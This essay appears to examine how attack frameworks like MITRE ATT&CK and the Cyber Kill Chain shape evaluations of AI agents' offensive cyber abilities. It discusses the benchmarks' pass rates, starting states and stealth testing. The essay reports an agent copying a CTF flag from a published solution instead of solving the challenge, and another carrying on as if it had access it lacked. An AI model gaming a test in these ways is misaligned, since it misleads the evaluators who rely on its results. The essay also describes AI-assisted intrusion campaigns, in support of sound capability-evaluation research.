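Planning comes closest to being covered. MITRE defines Reconnaissance as gathering information that an attacker can use to plan future operations, and Hutchins and colleagues include target selection in their first phase. An evaluator can record the research or the choice of victim, but neither framework has a separate category for turning that information into a workable route through a network. An AI system that gathers useful information but plans badly could still do well on Reconnaissance.

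The military kill chain ended with "assess", a step for checking results, but Lockheed Martin's seven phases have no equivalent. Hutchins and colleagues recognised that persistent attackers adjust to failure, but treated this mainly as a change between intrusion attempts.

Suppose the file server in the stolen-password example rejects the administrator's credentials, and the attacker goes back to look for another account. In the Cyber Kill Chain, all of this falls under actions on objectives. ATT&CK can record the second search under Credential Access, but its matrix doesn't show that the search followed a failure. The Unified Kill Chain can show the return from Lateral Movement to Credential Access, but not the reason for it. The attacker may have understood the error message, tried things at random or received advice from somebody else.

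In addition to their complaint about coordination, Guru and colleagues found that ATT&CK had no identifiers for "real-time pivot decisions". They use the phrase to mean an AI system changing direction during an attack, not the tunnelling that Pols calls pivoting.

They used version 18, so the current site is a better test. MITRE added AI techniques in version 20 but no new tactics, and none of the 15 tactics is for planning, adapting or coordinating. Individual techniques may still cover parts of this behaviour, but an evaluator would find them under a tactic with another purpose, not in a category that could have its own score.

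According to MITRE's entry for GTG-1002, the attackers ran servers that coordinated several tools at once and kept track of the operation between sessions. The tools connected to Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving AI models access to outside software. MITRE currently records all this under Compromise Infrastructure: Server, a technique for obtaining servers. It mentions only in the written summary of the campaign that human operators broke the attack into separate tasks for the Claude Code agents.

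The same limitation would affect a test with several AI agents. One agent might search for credentials while another explored the network and a third prepared data for removal. ATT&CK has categories for each agent's work, but none for whether the agents shared discoveries, avoided duplicating work or noticed that one of them had stopped. Two teams of agents could therefore produce the same list of techniques even if one had worked smoothly and the other had needed constant human help.

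ATT&CK's labels don't show how much of the work a human did. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude Code summarised the collected data, and a human operator reviewed and approved the summary before any data left the network. MITRE recorded this as Exfiltration Over Web Service, the same label it would have used if Claude Code had made the decision alone.

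## Categories drawn for detection, used to measure ability

An evaluator who scores an AI system by ATT&CK technique adopts MITRE's decisions about which behaviours count as one technique and which as several. MITRE makes those decisions for people who have to detect and stop attackers.

### How a behaviour earns its own entry

When MITRE learns of a behaviour that the catalogue doesn't describe, it can create a technique, add a sub-technique to an existing one, or widen an existing entry. Strom and colleagues list six factors that affect the choice:

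| Factor | What MITRE asks |
|---|---|
| Objective | What does the attacker accomplish? |
| Actions | How does the attacker do it? |
| Use | Which groups do it, and do they do it differently? |
| Requirements | Which files, permissions or other components does it need or affect? |
| Detection | What do defenders have to monitor to notice it? |
| Mitigation | What would prevent it, and does that also work against similar behaviour? |

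There is no formula for combining the answers, and Strom and colleagues call the process as much an art as a science. Their rule of thumb is that a new behaviour probably belongs in the entry for a known one if attackers carry out both in much the same way and defenders counter both in the same way.

Difficulty is not one of the six factors. The 2020 template for an entry requires text on detection and mitigation and has a field for the permissions an attacker needs, but it has no field for skill or time.

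Strom and colleagues work through two cases. The first is process injection, in which an attacker hides malicious code inside a harmless program that is already running. Typically the attacker's program requests access to the harmless one, loads code into it and forces it to run that code. This can defeat monitoring that tracks which program started which, and it may give the code the harmless program's permissions.

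Defenders need to monitor programs as they run to catch process injection reliably, and they struggle to prevent it because legitimate software does the same thing. Some related methods leave a file on the disk and start a new program, which gives defenders different chances to detect them. Many attacker groups use process injection, so MITRE made it a separate technique, with its variants as sub-techniques.

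The other case is SQL injection, which exploits a badly written website. Many sites pass what a visitor types, such as a search term, to a database. If the site doesn't check the text properly, an attacker can type something that the database runs as a command. The attacker may then be able to change data or make the server download and run other code.

Attackers can carry out SQL injection in many ways, but Strom and colleagues judged that defenders detect them all in much the same way, for example by searching web logs, and that secure programming prevents a large share of them. MITRE therefore treats SQL injection as a detail of the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application, which covers attacks on flaws in websites and other systems that outsiders can reach.

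MITRE draws its categories differently in catalogues made for other purposes. Its catalogue of threats to embedded devices (computers built into other equipment) has a separate entry for SQL injection, *TID-320*, which describes the device's failure to check its input. CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, also has an entry for SQL injection, which describes the attack step by step, from trying published examples to using the server's error messages to correct a failed attempt. An evaluator building SQL injection tasks would learn more from CAPEC than from ATT&CK.

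### Easy and hard tasks under one name

Exploit Public-Facing Application is a reasonable unit for a defender, but an attacker may find one task under it trivial and another close to impossible. The description reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application* refers readers to lists of the most common website flaws. It also covers attacks on network equipment and cites a Mandiant report on a zero-day in products from the firewall maker Fortinet. A later version of the Center's mappings links the same technique to SQL injection, several other kinds of injection and the exploitation of misconfigured systems.

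Attackers have software that automates SQL injection, and Strom and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would do it by hand. But finding a zero-day can take months of expert research, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out. A success rate for the technique that covers both therefore depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator chose.

Suppose a test has 20 tasks under the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application. An automated tool is enough for 15 of them, and the other five require finding an unknown flaw in a firewall. A system that solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones scores 75%. If another evaluator reverses the proportions, the same system scores 25%. Both evaluators could truthfully report their figure as the system's success rate for the technique.

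At the other extreme, a single routine command can make up almost an entire technique. Typing "ipconfig" on a Windows machine displays its network settings, and support staff often do this when fixing a connection. ATT&CK puts the command under System Network Configuration Discovery because attackers also use it to learn where they are. In a count of techniques performed, running it counts the same as breaking into a firewall through a previously unknown flaw.

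The technique labels can still be useful, but they need a measure of difficulty beside them, such as AISI's estimates of how long a task would take a human expert. Some evaluators have also made the categories finer. Rodriguez and colleagues use many of ATT&CK's names for the attack methods their tests cover, but they list SQL injection separately from Exploit Public-Facing Application.

### What attackers have already done

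ATT&CK now accepts only techniques documented in real attacks. *Contribute*, MITRE's current guidance for contributors, rules out hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and behaviour known only from red-team exercises.

The rule keeps defenders from preparing for attacks that nobody carries out, and an evaluator who starts from ATT&CK at least tests things that attackers do. Research attention can diverge badly from practice. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) counted more than 7,700 papers on adversarial examples in image classification, which are images altered so that an AI system misidentifies them. They knew of no documented case in which an attacker had used the main method studied in those papers to cause harm in a working system.

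Some attacks go unobserved because they are too hard to carry out. Strom and colleagues want to leave out theoretical techniques that are unlikely to appear "due to difficulty of use or low utility", but AI could reduce that difficulty. If an attack takes a specialist two months per victim, criminals may never use it, and ATT&CK would then have no entry for it. If an AI system could do the same work in an afternoon, an evaluator would want to know before the first real attack.

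Even after attackers adopt a method, someone has to notice it and provide evidence before MITRE can add it to ATT&CK, which is updated twice a year. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote in February 2025 that AI developers had already reported attackers using language models to research victims. MITRE added a technique for querying public AI services 14 months later, in version 19. ATT&CK also grows slowly, with 222 Enterprise techniques in version 19 and, according to MITRE's October release notes, only five more in version 20.

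A defender of ATT&CK could reply that MITRE doesn't always wait for a public report. The 2020 edition of Strom and colleagues' paper accepts four grades of evidence:

| Grade | Evidence that attackers use the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reported | Public sources describe real use |
| Reported, non-public | Private sources describe real use, and public sources show that the method exists |
| Underreported | Attackers probably use it, but reports are missing or only circumstantial |
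| Unreported | No source describes real use; this can include published red-team research |

Under the last grade, a method could enter the catalogue before its first known use.

That reply is now only partly right. The current guidance still recommends the 2020 paper but excludes methods that only red teams are known to have used, even if attackers are likely to copy them. Underreported behaviour may still qualify, because MITRE asks for "references or other evidence" of real use. But MITRE gives priority to suggestions with clear public references, which puts methods that victims don't disclose at a disadvantage.

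Some users add categories that ATT&CK lacks. In 2020, Strom and colleagues had little data on SQL injection against applications inside a company's network, which ATT&CK's term "public-facing" doesn't describe. The security firm WithSecure has added a category for these attacks, *Exploit Internal-Facing Application*, and labels it an extension of ATT&CK.

Evaluators can also leave room for new methods. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) labelled each step that AI agents took in CTF challenges. When an action matched no technique on their list, they treated it as a candidate for a new technique and had a person check it before adding it.

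ATT&CK usually has a label for an attack method because many of its entries are broad. An exploit too intricate for any human to have found would still be labelled "Exploit Public-Facing Application" if it worked against a web server. MITRE has also fitted some AI-related methods into broad entries. For example, an entry on invisible text characters, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, mentions attackers who use them to hide instructions for AI systems in emails.

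This is also a reason not to read too much into Guru and colleagues' finding that every action they recorded had a place in ATT&CK. A list with broad enough entries can accommodate almost anything. The security company Positive Technologies argues in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the underlying actions stay the same. If so, missing labels are a smaller problem for evaluators than the lack of any record of speed or cost in the labels, since those are what AI changes.

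### Why a full matrix isn't the goal

ATT&CK's matrix format encourages people to colour in its cells, but Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK isn't a checklist, that a full matrix shouldn't be the goal, and that covering every technique is unrealistic. They also write that ATT&CK is "not an exhaustive enumeration of attack vectors against software", and recommend CAPEC and CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, for that purpose.

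A company defending its network would overwhelm its analysts with false alerts if it raised an alarm every time somebody ran ipconfig, so logging the command may be enough. But that log doesn't cover the whole technique, because an attacker can get the same information through PowerShell. Nobody can list all such procedures in advance, since attackers keep inventing new ones.

The same warning applies to AI evaluations, where passing one test of a technique shows only that the system can carry out one procedure. A system that can read network settings with ipconfig may fail on a machine where that command is blocked. Strom and colleagues expect anyone who maps their work to ATT&CK to be able to explain which procedures they cover, and AI evaluators would benefit from doing the same.

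Percentages of the ATT&CK matrix are easy to misread. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 test questions of the kind an attacker might ask an AI assistant, and sorted them by ATT&CK tactic. Collection has the highest figure in their table, 15.6%, which is 17 questions divided by 109 techniques. This equals the share of techniques covered only if each question concerns a different technique, and in that case each covered technique is tested by just one question.

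Using more techniques also does not mean that an attacker or AI system is more capable. In Guru and colleagues' data, the number of techniques a user sought help with correlated only weakly with the user's risk score (r = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Milner and colleagues compared four sets of CTF challenges. AI agents used a median of nine techniques in Cybench but recovered the flag in only 36% of runs, while they used a median of 2.5 in InterCode-CTF and recovered it in 79%.

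Milner and colleagues interpret the many techniques in Cybench as "thrashing, not skill". The comparison alone can't establish this, because Cybench's challenges may be harder and need more attempts. It does show that a long list of techniques can accompany a poor result.

### What defenders get out of it

The best reason to use these frameworks anyway is that defenders already use them. A result tied to a stage of an attack can guide an organisation's spending and help red teams imitate attackers equipped with AI, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out.

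ATT&CK makes it fairly easy to get from a test result to a defence. Version 20 contains 703 detection strategies and 44 types of mitigation for Enterprise networks. If an evaluation shows that AI systems have become good at a technique, a security team can look up how to detect it and check whether its own monitoring would catch it. A score for "cryptography" doesn't lead to a similar list of defences. ATT&CK's grouping makes techniques uneven as tests of ability, but it is useful here because everything under one technique tends to call for similar defences.

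The frameworks also show what an evaluation has left out. When Lukošiūtė and Swanda sorted their questions by tactic, Resource Development, Initial Access and Lateral Movement had none. An overall score wouldn't have shown this, nor would a list of questions sorted by programming language or difficulty. The gaps don't prove that the test is bad, since it was meant to measure help from a chat assistant, but they make it clear that the test provides no evidence about lateral movement.

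Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a high score for a real attack technique doesn't measure danger, though the familiar label can make it look as if it does. Estimating risk also requires knowing how often attackers would use the capability and how much harm would follow.

Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another group's count fell sharply that year, and the group attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited the attackers.

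Those figures are now old, and the paper acknowledged that attackers might be adopting AI gradually. The distinction still holds for newer systems. A test can show that a model writes convincing emails, but finding out whether that was what attackers lacked requires studying the attackers.

### Sorting by skill instead

The main alternative is to sort challenges by the knowledge they require, as CTF contests do. A contest might have separate categories for attacking websites, breaking encryption and reverse engineering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test set of more than 100 public CTF challenges chosen by skill category. OpenAI also used a cyber range to test whether models could carry out a whole operation.

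Testing models on separate challenges sorted by topic has practical advantages. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, note that these challenges are easier to score and analyse than contests in which teams attack each other's networks, though less realistic. They also cite research showing that people can apply what they learn in capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges to real security testing. Skill categories also help developers, because a poor cryptography score suggests what a model needs to learn.

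The categories are loosely defined. Happe and Cito's list of typical CTF topics includes both privilege escalation, which is a tactic in ATT&CK, and cryptography, which is a field of knowledge. OpenAI's set has a "miscellaneous" category that ranges from general problem-solving to advanced security techniques. A low score also does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) tested technical knowledge separately and found that models had trouble applying what they knew to particular problems. Missing tools and awkward test environments also limited their performance.

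The biggest omission is most of what happens after the break-in. Milner and colleagues examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. They labelled each step with a skill-specific technique and a phase from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide to testing security by attacking. Fewer than 2% of the steps came after exploitation, and 80% of those were reading the flag. A model could do well in every skill category without having to move to a second machine or stay in a network for a week.

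Sorting by phase also hides differences between skills. In the same data, agents in the exploitation phase mostly did similar things whatever the subject, except in web challenges. The most common exploitation technique, at 40%, was writing and running a script to solve the challenge. The differences between skills appeared one phase earlier, in vulnerability analysis, where the agents looked for the weakness. They used 126 techniques in that phase, and none accounted for more than 18% of the steps.

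None of the three frameworks has a separate category for vulnerability analysis. An evaluator who relies on them may miss the part of the work where skills differ most, at least in CTF challenges. AI models labelled the steps in this study, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Human researchers who checked a sample agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an agent had carried out an attack and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had not demonstrated one.

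Looking at the steps also revealed successes that didn't belong under any attack skill. In one web challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag from it. This would count as web exploitation in a table sorted by skill, and a table sorted by phase would contain the same error if the evaluator labelled only the challenge and not the model's actions. Across all the challenges, Milner and colleagues could trace 72.9% of the recovered flags to an attack the agent had carried out.

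*CRAKEN* (2025), which presents an AI agent for capture-the-flag challenges, labels existing challenges with ATT&CK techniques. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 3 of the 17 challenges under Exploit Public-Facing Application and 3 of the 11 under Brute Force.

The labels fit some puzzles poorly. *CRAKEN* counts Brute Force among its cryptography techniques, but in ATT&CK that term means guessing passwords or recovering them from stolen hashes. The paper also assigns nine challenges to Weaken Encryption, which in ATT&CK means tampering with a network device to make its encryption easier to break. A contestant who breaks a badly designed cipher has done neither. The puzzles were never designed to test real attack techniques, though the resulting table looks like evidence about them.

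The safer course is to give every task both labels from the start. Suppose an evaluator sets 40 tasks, half about flaws in web software and half about reverse engineering, and divides each half equally between getting into a network and moving through it. With invented results:

| Skill | Getting in | Moving between machines | Total for skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web flaws | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 50% |
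| Reverse engineering | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 50% |
| Total for phase | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The system looks mediocre in every category, whether its results are totalled by skill or by phase. Only the four inner cells show that it gets in easily through web flaws and, once inside, moves easily by reverse engineering programs. A defender who saw only the totals would have no reason to fix the website first.

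## Turning phases into separate tests

"Lateral movement" is a phase in the Unified Kill Chain and a tactic in ATT&CK. To turn it into a test, an evaluator has to decide what the AI system controls at the start, which tools and information it may use, what result counts as a pass, and what record will prove that result. Two evaluators who choose differently can publish very different scores under the same name.

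### What a test has to specify

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines each of its 203 persistence tests as T = (c, e, g, V). The access the agent receives and the interfaces it may use are c, the machine's initial state is e, and the goal, including what the agent must leave intact, is g. V is an ordered list of checks that the agent doesn't see.

Every test starts on a machine that is already compromised, so it can measure whether an agent can keep its access even if the agent is bad at breaking in. The researchers also confirmed that every task has a working solution, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the task was impossible.

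To check the result, the test software removes the agent's original access and then, depending on the task, restarts services or reboots the machine. It uses a new random value after each disruption, so an agent can't pass by replaying old output. An agent also fails if it has impaired the machine's normal operation. DeepSeek-V4-pro's foothold survived the final disruption in 40.9% of tasks, but the model passed only 37.9% because of this extra condition.

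The record matters because agents in capture-the-flag (CTF) tests sometimes find a flag without carrying out the intended attack. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags supported by the agents' logs, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6%. The models' ranking also changed considerably, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings.

A simpler check looked only at the command that first produced the flag. It marked 28.2% of the well-supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it was practically useless. The same command can be part of real analysis in one run and reveal an exposed flag by luck in another, so an evaluator has to keep the whole sequence of actions.

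Strict checks can also understate what an agent achieved. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) use marker files to tell whether an agent controls a machine as an ordinary user or as its administrator. They acknowledge that automatic checks of this kind may miss partial progress and valid attacks by routes the designers didn't expect.

The information given to a system can change its score as much as its access does. Liu and colleagues ran the same post-compromise tasks with three amounts of help. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded in 31.7% of the tasks when given only the address of the entry point, and in 46.3% when given a map of the network and details of its weaknesses.

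Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two phases separately in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*. Their agents first had to identify the flaw in a web application. If an agent failed, the researchers told it which flaw was there and let it attempt the exploit anyway, so a failure in the first phase did not automatically count as a failure in the second.

The paper's summary contrasts a success rate of up to 90% at exploitation, measured with a library of tested attack templates, with about 50% at finding the flaw, measured without it. The gap is much smaller under equal conditions. Without the library, the agent behind the 90% figure identified 54% of the flaws and exploited 66%, and with it the agent managed 90% at both. Two of the other four agents had identical rates for the two phases without the library. The library made more difference than the phase did, so an exploitation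 score means little unless the evaluator says what reference material the agent had.

### Lateral movement with and without credentials

Suppose an evaluator wants to test lateral movement between two machines. The agent passes if it retrieves a random string stored only on the second machine, and logs from both machines must show that it got there through the first. That settles the success condition and the record, but the evaluator could still choose any of these starting states:

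| Version | What the agent has at the start | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | An ordinary account on the first machine | Find the second machine, obtain credentials for it and get in |
| Named target | The same account and the name of the second machine | Obtain credentials and get in |
| Supplied credentials | The same account, the name and valid credentials | Get in |

Suppose an agent obtains credentials in 25% of attempts and, once it has them, gets in 80% of the time. If there is no other way in, it will score 80% when given credentials and 20% when given only a named target (0.25 × 0.8). Both figures are correct, and a report could give either one as the success rate for lateral movement.

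The 80% figure is useful to a company whose passwords have already leaked. It is little help in predicting how an intruder with only an ordinary account would do, because the evaluator has removed the step at which this agent usually fails, which ATT&CK calls Credential Access. Removing it is a good way to test lateral movement alone, provided that the evaluator reports the omission and tests Credential Access separately.

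*LMDG* (2025), which generates attack data for research on detecting lateral movement, has a scenario with the easier kind of start, where the attacker already holds a local administrator's credentials. *LMDG* notes that automating the attack becomes harder if the attacker has to extract more credentials along the way.

A starting state should also be one that an earlier phase could produce. "Control of a machine" can mean several things, since one flaw might let an attacker read files while another lets them send traffic into the rest of the network. In *RangeFactory* (2026), a system for building cyber ranges, one AI agent exploits a flaw, then another tests what the resulting access allows, and only the abilities it confirms go into the record. The designer can then start the next step from the confirmed result of the previous one.

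### Order and the score

The three frameworks treat the order of phases differently, so each suggests a different way to combine test results. For example, an agent might gain entry in 20% of attempts when it exploits a flaw and in 50% when it uses credentials it has found.

Every phase is necessary in the Cyber Kill Chain, so an evaluator who follows it strictly would count only entries that involved exploitation and report a rate of 20%. If the agent then reaches its target half the time, the evaluator would multiply the two rates and get 10% for the whole attack.

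ATT&CK treats tactics as unordered tags, so an evaluator could report both entry rates, 20% and 50%, under their respective techniques. The framework has no rule for combining the two rates, and their average, 35%, does not represent the probability of any event.

The Unified Kill Chain allows loops and skipped phases, as Pols found in real attacks. What matters then is whether the agent got in by any permitted route. With both routes open and independent of each other, the agent fails only if both fail, so it gets in 60% of the time:

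1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.60

The chance of completing the whole attack rises from 10% to 30%. This calculation still assumes the agent does equally well inside the network however it entered. An agent that entered with valid credentials may find lateral movement easier, so the evaluator should measure the second step separately for each kind of entry.

Independence between the two routes is a strong assumption, and it fails if both depend on the same earlier success. Suppose the agent finds the right server in half its attempts. When it does, the credentials always work and the exploit works 40% of the time. The separate rates are still 50% and 20%, but the combined rate is only 50%, because the exploit never succeeds when the credentials would fail. At the other extreme, if the two routes never succeed in the same attempt, the combined rate is 70%.

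Trying one route can also make the other less likely to work. If the agent always tries the exploit first, and half of its failures alert an administrator who changes the passwords, its combined success rate is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40, which is worse than using the credentials alone. A shared limit on time or tokens could have a similar effect. The safest course is to run the test with both routes open, count the successes, and use the separate rates to explain the result.

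A score for a loop also needs a stated limit on attempts, because repeated attempts raise the chance of success. An agent with an independent 20% chance each time would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). But attempts at the same task are seldom independent. In Liu and colleagues' post-compromise tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 31.7% of tasks on average and in 43.9% at least once in three attempts. Three independent attempts at 31.7% each would have given 68%. The agent evidently failed some tasks repeatedly, and more attempts at those would help less than the formula suggests.

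Chain scoring still works well where one step depends on another. Chen and colleagues divide persistence into six levels and give credit for a level only if the agent has passed all the earlier ones. This makes sense because, for example, an operating system can't load a configuration file that doesn't exist. GPT-5.6-sol, the best of the five models when all used the same agent software, passed level one (writing a valid file or script) in 74.9% of tasks, level two (getting the system to accept it) in 56.2%, and level six (surviving a reboot or similar reset) in 44.8%. More than half of the drop from level one to level six occurred between the first two levels, which a single pass rate wouldn't have shown.

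### Steps and lasting conditions

Obtaining a password or reaching another machine is a step with a beginning and an end, whereas stealth has to last through the other steps. Command and control is partly both, because the attacker has to open a channel and then keep it working. Persistence is similar, which is why Chen and colleagues disrupt the machine after the agent has finished its work.

An evaluator can't test stealth alone, so it is better to run the same task with and without monitoring. Suppose an agent reaches its target in 60 of 100 runs without monitoring. In another 100 runs, the evaluator records alarms but doesn't respond to them. The agent again reaches the target in 60 runs, but sets off an alarm first in 45 of them. Its completion rate is 60%, and its undetected completion rate is 15%.

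The alarm rate alone would be misleading, because an agent that does nothing sets off no alarms. The evaluator also has to keep the starting state, tools and time limit the same in both sets of runs. To test command and control, the evaluator can monitor outgoing traffic during the same task, and in further runs cut the channel midway to see whether the agent restores it.

If defenders respond to alarms, the test measures something broader. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. On a more complex business network, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

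These results aren't a pure measure of stealth, because the defender also strengthened the machines' security. An attacker could therefore fail without anyone noticing it. (Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, which have a commercial interest in the subject.)

Detection doesn't guarantee a good defence either. On the business network, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but it locked itself out and failed to change the stolen credentials. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. An evaluator who recorded only the outcome would have missed the detection.

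Chen and colleagues also ran 128 of their tasks with and without security controls. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate was 40.6% without them and 13.3% with them. These controls block forbidden actions, for example by refusing software without a valid signature, so the comparison shows how well agents cope with obstacles, not how well they hide. Liu and colleagues' logs are closer to evidence about stealth. Some of their agents could modify a blocked program until antivirus software let it through, but the agents still repeatedly set off decoy systems and left warnings in logs.

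### A Canadian study of lateral movement

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these choices. Canada's National Research Council carried out the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with researchers from the University of Windsor. The team built an isolated Windows business network and tested five models from late 2025 on two lateral movement scenarios.

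The first scenario is a chain of nine tasks. The agent prepares a machine it already controls, obtains an administrator's credentials, uses them to reach another system, reads a protected file and cleans up. The second has ten tasks and more moves between machines, and the agent has to recover and reuse a password.

Each task has a validation signal, which is an observable result such as a new working connection, a file the agent has read, or a tool that is no longer on the machine. A language model marks each task as met or unmet and gives a reason. This separates what the agent tried from what it achieved and gives partial credit to a run that stops halfway.

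The researchers compared three modes of operation. In the expert-defined mode, the agent follows a fixed list of tasks written by a person. In the self-scaffolded mode, it receives the objective and some background knowledge and writes its own list, including the success criteria. In the fully autonomous mode, it receives little more than the objective and its first foothold, and has to map the network as well. The table gives tasks completed out of tasks set:

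| Model | Scenario 1: expert | Scenario 1: own plan | Scenario 1: autonomous | Scenario 2: expert | Scenario 2: own plan | Scenario 2: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
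| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

Mamun and colleagues conclude that expert plans lead to higher completion rates, which holds for every model in the second scenario and for the three strongest in the first. In the first scenario, expert plans also saved effort. Sonnet 4.5 finished in 17 minutes with 129,000 tokens when it followed an expert plan, but its autonomous run lasted 199 minutes and used 1.25 million tokens. In the second scenario, three of the four models used more tokens with the expert plan than on their autonomous runs.

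The percentages aren't comparable between modes, though, because the agents wrote their own task lists in two of them. An agent can raise its score by splitting easy work into many small tasks, without getting any closer to the file. All three modes could be compared by whether the agent read the file, but the results tables don't include that.

Two runs in the first scenario show how far task counts and outcomes can diverge. Opus 4.5, working from its own plan, never obtained administrator credentials but found another way to the protected file and read it. Scored as a strict chain, the run would have earned no credit from the missing credentials onward. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 tasks (80%) in its autonomous run, but the four it failed included access to the final target.

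Even the expert's list includes tasks that aren't necessary for the attack to succeed. In the first scenario, the last two tasks are removing the tools and restoring the machine's monitoring, which come after the agent has read the file. An agent that stole the file but skipped this cleanup would score 7 out of 9.

The starting state is also less clear than it should be. In the paper's general description, the attacker starts with a low-privilege foothold. But in the first scenario an administrator is logged in on the compromised machine, which the paper calls a privileged foothold, and the second scenario starts with administrative access to a server. The agents still had to obtain more credentials, and this was one of the steps where they most often failed. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes on a credential task without success, then carried on as if it had the access it needed. It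 tried an old password on a new machine, but it didn't work, and the run ended short of the goal.

The scores are upper bounds, since the table shows only the best of several runs for each combination. The same model acted as agent and judge within a run. The researchers checked every verdict by hand in the expert-defined runs but report no such check for the other two modes, where the agent also wrote the success criteria. Newer models have completed much longer attacks on AISI's ranges, so the study is now more useful for its method than as a guide to current ability.

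Mamun and colleagues' evaluation doesn't measure stealth. In the first scenario, the agent's first task includes switching off the machine's protection, which stays off for the rest of the attack. They suggest testing detectability next, and note that their agents left the kinds of traces that standard security tools look for.

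## Google DeepMind's evaluation built on the kill chain

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind planned their 2025 evaluation around the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain. They wanted to find out how much cheaper AI could make each phase for an attacker, as well as whether a model could carry it out.

Rodriguez and colleagues organised their evaluation by attack phase to help defenders, who can't tell from a reverse engineering score which defences to improve. If a company learns that AI has made researching targets much cheaper, it can expect more attacks that begin with good research and prepare its staff for them. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) adds that established frameworks such as ATT&CK "were not designed to account for attackers using AI to breach a system". ATT&CK doesn't record how much a technique costs attackers,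 and Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to change those costs.

### From 12,000 records to a cost score

Rodriguez and colleagues began by choosing a set of attack types. They drew mainly on over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, compiled by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They also used Mandiant's data, a public list of major incidents, security companies' reports and advice from experts. They kept the types that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI.

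Google DeepMind's researchers describe their selection as seven types of attack, but their table names only six: phishing, malware, denial of service, man-in-the-middle attacks (secretly intercepting communication between two parties), SQL injection and zero-day attacks. These overlap, since a phishing email can deliver malware that uses a zero-day exploit. The selection also leans towards attacks that AI could help with, so averaging across it would probably overstate AI's effect on cyberattacks in general.

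The records show what attackers were asking AI to do in each phase:

| Phase | Examples of attempted use |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Look up the staff of a target organisation |
| Weaponization | Add encryption to malware, invent company profiles |
| Delivery and exploitation | Write more persuasive fraudulent business emails |
| Installation | Install an Outlook plug-in without the user noticing |
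| Command and control | Write code to read a Windows machine's event log remotely |
| Actions on objectives | Find sensitive documents in a large collection |

The phases were already hard to separate at this point. In this table, Rodriguez and colleagues merged delivery with exploitation, and they listed reverse engineering of security software under both the merged phase and reconnaissance.

Next they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that make an attack demanding. They considered time, human labour, specialised knowledge and the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets. For phishing, the bottlenecks were researching the target, making the malicious attachment or link, and getting it to the victim. For a zero-day attack, they included finding the flaw, writing a reliable exploit and using it before anyone issued a patch. The published analysis lists such bottlenecks without estimating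 how demanding each one is.

The researchers then designed tests for the bottlenecks. In principle, each test should measure how much time AI saves, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and whether it can repeat the work elsewhere. The method's last stage combines these measurements into a "cost differential score" for the model, possibly giving more weight to attacks or bottlenecks that are common or critical.

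Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for the score. A simple version would divide the total saving by the total cost:

S = Σ cᵢrᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is what phase i costs an attacker today, and rᵢ is the share of that cost that AI removes. With invented numbers for one attack:

| Phase | Days without AI | Days with AI | Saving within the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 5 | 1 | 80% |
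| Weaponization | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| Delivery | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The other four phases together | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Whole attack | 20 | 13.5 | 32.5% |

AI halves the work of delivery in this example, but that saves only half a day. Cutting weaponization by a fifth saves two days.

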